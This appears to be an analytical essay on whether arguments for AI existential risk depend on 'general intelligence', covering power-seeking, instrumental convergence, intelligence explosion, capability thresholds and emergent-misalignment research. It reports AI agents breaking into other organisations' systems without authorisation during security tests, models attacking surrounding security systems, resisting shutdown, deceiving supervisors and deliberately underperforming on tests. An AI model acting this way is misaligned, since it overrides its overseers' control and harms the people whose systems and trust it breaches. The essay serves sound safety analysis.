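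The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument tries to fill this gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its steps. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. Each step is open to doubt, but Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation doesn't apply, because the argument doesn't use the word "intelligence", which they think is ambiguous.

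### What each argument needs

The case for existential risk combines several arguments, and they don't all need the same kind of intelligence:

| Argument | General factor? | General capacity? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | Helpful, but not essential | Skill at getting round whatever people use to stop the system |
| Instrumental convergence | No | To some degree | Goals, and enough knowledge to see how its own situation affects them |
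| Intelligence explosion | No | Not necessarily | Skill at building better AI systems, and other abilities that improve along with it |

**Loss of control.** A system can escape its operators' control if it is better at a few relevant tasks than they are at stopping it. These might include breaking into computers, copying itself and deceiving its supervisors. Even a simple computer virus can spread further than its author intended. General intelligence would make a system harder to stop, because the system could look for another route whenever people blocked one.

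Müller and Cannon meant that a superintelligent AI would *definitely* be out of control. After a commenter pointed out that most people who worry about existential risk claim only that it *could* be, Müller and Cannon conceded that the argument might not need certainty. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, perhaps causing a catastrophe.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. People could see the harm without agreeing on whether the agents were generally intelligent. However, these incidents don't show that superintelligent AI is possible or that people couldn't control it.

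**Instrumental convergence** is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to cure malaria could both benefit from more computers, and neither could work towards its goal after being switched off.

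Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea mathematically. He assumes that an agent chooses whatever it expects to satisfy its goals best, and represents our ignorance of those goals by treating them as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose, for example, that a machine can bring about any one of three outcomes if it stays on, and that a fourth happens if it shuts down. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the machine's favourite has a 3/4 probability of being one of the first three, so most possible goals give it a reason to stay on.

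Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents will seek power by default has some truth but may not predict much. Often neither of two options gives an agent more power than the other. For example, whether an agent would rather control a bank or command an army may depend on its goals. The prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

None of this requires a general factor, since it applies to a single agent, but it does require some breadth. A chess program has no representation of its off switch, so it doesn't try to prevent shutdown. An agent that resisted shutdown would have to understand the switch and the people who might use it, but not poetry or organic chemistry. The degree of generality that MIRI attributes to people would be more than enough.

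Thorstad's main objection is that the usual arguments fail to show that an agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that power is useful to the agent is not enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He agrees that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he argues that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up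 its research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful and seeking it at any cost is important, but the conversation with GPT-4o adds little, because a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it would do halfway through a long task. Häggström's point about knowledge and motivation also applies here, since a model can give the right answer to a moral question without having the corresponding goal.

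**An intelligence explosion.** In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* interprets the best-known version of this claim as being about growth in the *general intelligence* of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

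Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require general intelligence. It requires some ability, perhaps programming, that increases a system's power to create successors with more of that ability. It also requires that people can build a system with more of this ability than they have. The first such system could be less intelligent than a person overall.

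The crucial assumption is that each improvement leads to another of proportionate size. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th improvement takes the ability past 100 times its original level. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 22%. Calling the ability "intelligence" doesn't settle which pattern is more likely.

The argument also depends on how we measure the ability. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where growth from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 becomes a steady climb from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. He therefore requires a scale that fits our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. Particular skills are easier to check than intelligence, because we can ask what a system can now do, such as find a program flaw that no expert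 could find.

An explosion in programming ability would matter most if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning or designing weapons, improved along with it. These abilities would need to be correlated only across successive systems of one type, which doesn't require a positive manifold or a benchmark factor. Chalmers warns that correlations found in people may not hold in machines, and expects that some abilities, such as wisdom, may not keep up with the rest.

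## What can alignment work rely on if general intelligence is ill-defined?

If the arguments about risk need only certain skills and goals, alignment researchers may be able to do without a definition of general intelligence. But they disagree about the word "alignment" too. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that go by the name "AI alignment", and argue that work towards one can set back another. Part of the disagreement is about what researchers are trying to align:

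| Ideal | What they want to align | With what | Does it presuppose general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that can be measured on a task | The developers' intentions | No, except in a special version for AGI |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside moral or social standard | No |
| Takeover avoidance | The outcomes that AGIs or superintelligent systems work towards | Outcomes other than a takeover | Less than it seems |

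We can judge a program's task reliability and social judiciousness without deciding whether it is generally intelligent. For example, a video site's recommendation program is reliable if it gets viewers to click as often as its owners hoped, but it isn't socially judicious if it also makes those viewers addicted.

The special version of task reliability says that an AGI is aligned to the extent that it can coordinate its narrow skills to serve some goal. This definition relies on the disputed concept of general intelligence, but developers can leave that concept out and check whether a particular system does its job.

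Jha and colleagues apply takeover avoidance to AGIs and superintelligent systems, but their definition does not require general intelligence. Under it, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Even a narrow trading program would be misaligned if it crashed a market to make a profit.

The ideals can conflict in practice. Someone worried about misinformation wants models to make fewer false statements, but someone worried about a takeover may object that the same improvement makes models more competent, and so better at deceiving their supervisors. Agreeing on a definition of general intelligence wouldn't end this dispute, because they disagree about whether greater competence makes models safer or more dangerous.

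Jha and colleagues go too far when they infer that anyone who prefers another ideal to takeover avoidance must find a takeover implausible. A researcher could think a takeover quite likely and still work on biased medical software, because she knows how to fix it.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies already use *capability thresholds* as a partial substitute for the concept of AGI. Each threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, and the company links it to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

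A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also watched Astra combine several previously unknown flaws to break out of a browser and run commands on the computer.

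OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it launched the model with the slogan quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI based the restrictions on what Astra could do to computer systems, and could impose them without deciding whether Astra was an AGI.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also describes dangers concretely. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon. The higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

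Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the probable cause.

These thresholds are easier to apply than "AGI", but they still need judgement. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses all the available evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having done so because it can't rule this out. The rules also change, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

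### What the thresholds miss

A list of dangerous skills covers only those that someone thought of and knows how to test. Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could be dangerous, but for now it tests only AI research. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. According to The Decoder, OpenAI keeps a separate list of dangers that it doesn't yet understand or can't test well, including models that copy themselves and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

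One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that it must be measurable. This is sensible for a company that has to set a threshold, but a danger can be just as serious if nobody can measure it.

Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of skills. Suppose a model can't break into a hospital's network from outside or run a propaganda campaign, so it stays below the thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation. It might still talk a receptionist into revealing a password and use well-known methods once it is inside. OpenAI does allow for some combinations, since its tiers for loss of control cover how well a model can work alone, deceive people and act without permission.

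But the top tier for loss of control applies to a model that outperforms the most expert people on "most complex projects". Like any definition of AGI, this phrase depends on a task distribution. Astra might beat every expert at complex software projects and still be unable to run a complex building site.

Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration also relies on a general notion of ability, because it refers to the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two normal years' progress, or roughly an 81-fold gain. The example specifies precisely what goes into the models, but to find out whether the models themselves improved twice as fast, Anthropic would need a single scale of ability. Chalmers's warning that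 growth can look explosive on one scale and steady on another would then apply.

### When one overall score helps

Developers can't test everything, so they may want to predict an untested skill from a model's overall score, such as its position on the benchmark factor. How well this works depends on the correlation, r, between the overall score and the skill. If the relationship is a straight line, the typical size of the prediction error, in standard deviations of the skill, is

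$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Predictions from the overall score have an error of about 0.44 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9, and 0.8 when it is 0.6. An error of 0.8 is only a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average every time.

The difference matters most near a threshold. Suppose the overall score predicts that a new model will fall one standard deviation short of a dangerous level of skill, and that the errors follow a bell curve. If the correlation is 0.9, there is about a 1% chance that the model has reached the dangerous level. If it is 0.6, the chance is about 11%. A developer with a hundred possible dangers to check could reasonably use the overall score to decide which to test first, but skipping a test for a serious danger because of a correlation of 0.6 would be reckless.

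These calculations also assume that the new model resembles the old ones. A company might train its next model intensively on computer security, which would raise that skill far above what the overall score predicts. If the new model is more capable than any before it, the prediction also extrapolates beyond the data.

Safety training can also distort the correlation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing the ordinary version of Astra could therefore underestimate its cyber skill. OpenAI avoided this by reporting results from a version with fewer restrictions.

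### Do values spread across tasks as skills do?

Alignment researchers also need to know whether a model that has learned to behave well in one situation will behave well in others. OpenAI revised its guidelines for model behaviour in October 2026, partly to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits current models don't yet fully follow the guidelines.

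One way to study how values spread is to teach a model something bad and see where else it misbehaves. *Fine-tuning* gives a finished model extra training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks completed with insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues also produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

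The original test had only eight questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 822 real chatbot requests, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. They fine-tuned six models on the bad code or one of the three kinds of bad advice, in 12 combinations, and had another AI model rate how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

Before the fine-tuning, Li and colleagues recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads a text, and used them to measure how far each request was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more evil answers to requests closer to that average, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answer was. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

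The true relationship is probably weaker than −0.73. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 requests, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer of each model with the best correlation. The AI judge's ratings also correlated at only about 0.6 with a person's. Still, the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations.

Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in a different format without changing their content, such as by turning medical advice into lines of code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If fine-tuning had simply turned the models evil, the format should have mattered much less.

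Researchers disagree about whether one thing lies behind all of a model's bad behaviour, much as they do about g. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in similar ways, which suggested a general "misalignment direction". Li and colleagues confirmed the similarity for medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but found almost none between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the model behaved worse.

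Misalignment spread unevenly in other experiments too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also partly predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), fine-tuning produced misalignment, but small changes to the training data made a large difference. The researchers found that answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once.

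*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of values with skills. Researchers taught a model several artificial tasks across five domains, then trained it to misbehave in one domain. The misbehaviour spread further to other domains on tasks the model had learned well. This may be because the model uses the same internal processes across domains for tasks it has mastered, so changing those processes affects its behaviour in all of them. But the correlation is based on only six tasks.

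So bad behaviour can spread well beyond the training examples, but it spreads unevenly. We can't assume that good behaviour spreads in the same way. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement in one kind of situation, but it doesn't show whether Astra would be as restrained when managing a company's accounts.

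The worrying case is one where a model's skills transfer to a new task but its good behaviour doesn't. Researchers could look for such cases without defining general intelligence, though they would have to choose which tasks to test. They could train a model on one task, then measure its competence and conduct on increasingly different tasks.

### One agent or many services?

Another approach is to get broad abilities without building a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing aircraft parts. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing to meet new needs, unlike a fixed set of programs.

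Drexler thinks human learning is a misleading model for AI. A person learns by acting and carries the same mind from one job to the next. Developers can instead pool the experience of a million cars, train a new driving program in a laboratory, test it thoroughly, and then install a version that no longer learns.

Drexler allows each service to know about things outside its job. A good translator needs to know about history, chemistry and psychology, but it only has to turn one text into another and then stop. He argues that a system with such a limited task has no need to preserve itself or acquire resources, however intelligent it is. For alignment, the range of tasks a system performs may therefore matter more than the breadth of its knowledge.

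One objection to Drexler's proposal is that people want one agent that can handle a whole job. Someone moving house would like the same assistant to compare flats, read the lease, book a van and remember that they have a cat. If separate services share the work, somebody has to pass information between them. Drexler can answer that another service could do the coordinating, but a coordinator with access to the user's money, messages and plans is already much like the agent he hoped to make unnecessary.

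OpenAI's Astra gives some support to each side. OpenAI offers it to ChatGPT subscribers and software developers as one model for many kinds of work, which suggests that the company expects customers to want a single general model. This doesn't show that linked services would have served them worse. Other evidence supports Drexler's view. OpenAI uses separate systems to check Astra's reasoning and actions, and these can stop a task. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the software around it.

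OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The test had a definite purpose and an end, so the break-in is a warning about relying on limited tasks. Drexler could reply that the agents had access to far more than the task required. That is a good reason to restrict access, but it means that a narrow task isn't enough by itself to make a capable system safe. He accepts that malicious people could misuse the services in his model, and that a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

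### What would be lost by dropping "AGI"?

Without the term "AGI", researchers would need another name for systems with broad abilities, and a list of capability thresholds doesn't supply one. A program that can only find software flaws might reach the same cyber threshold as a model that can also write persuasive messages, rent computers and hire people online. The model would be much harder to contain, so a word for that difference is useful.

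Abandoning the term would also make it harder to connect new research with decades of older work. OpenAI still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the public would find it harder to hold the company to that promise if nobody used the term.

The EU's AI Act already offers an alternative to "general intelligence". It regulates "general-purpose" AI models and has extra rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". "General-purpose" describes a model's range of uses without implying that the model thinks like a person or has reached a person's level. But the term leaves open how many uses are enough and which ones matter most.
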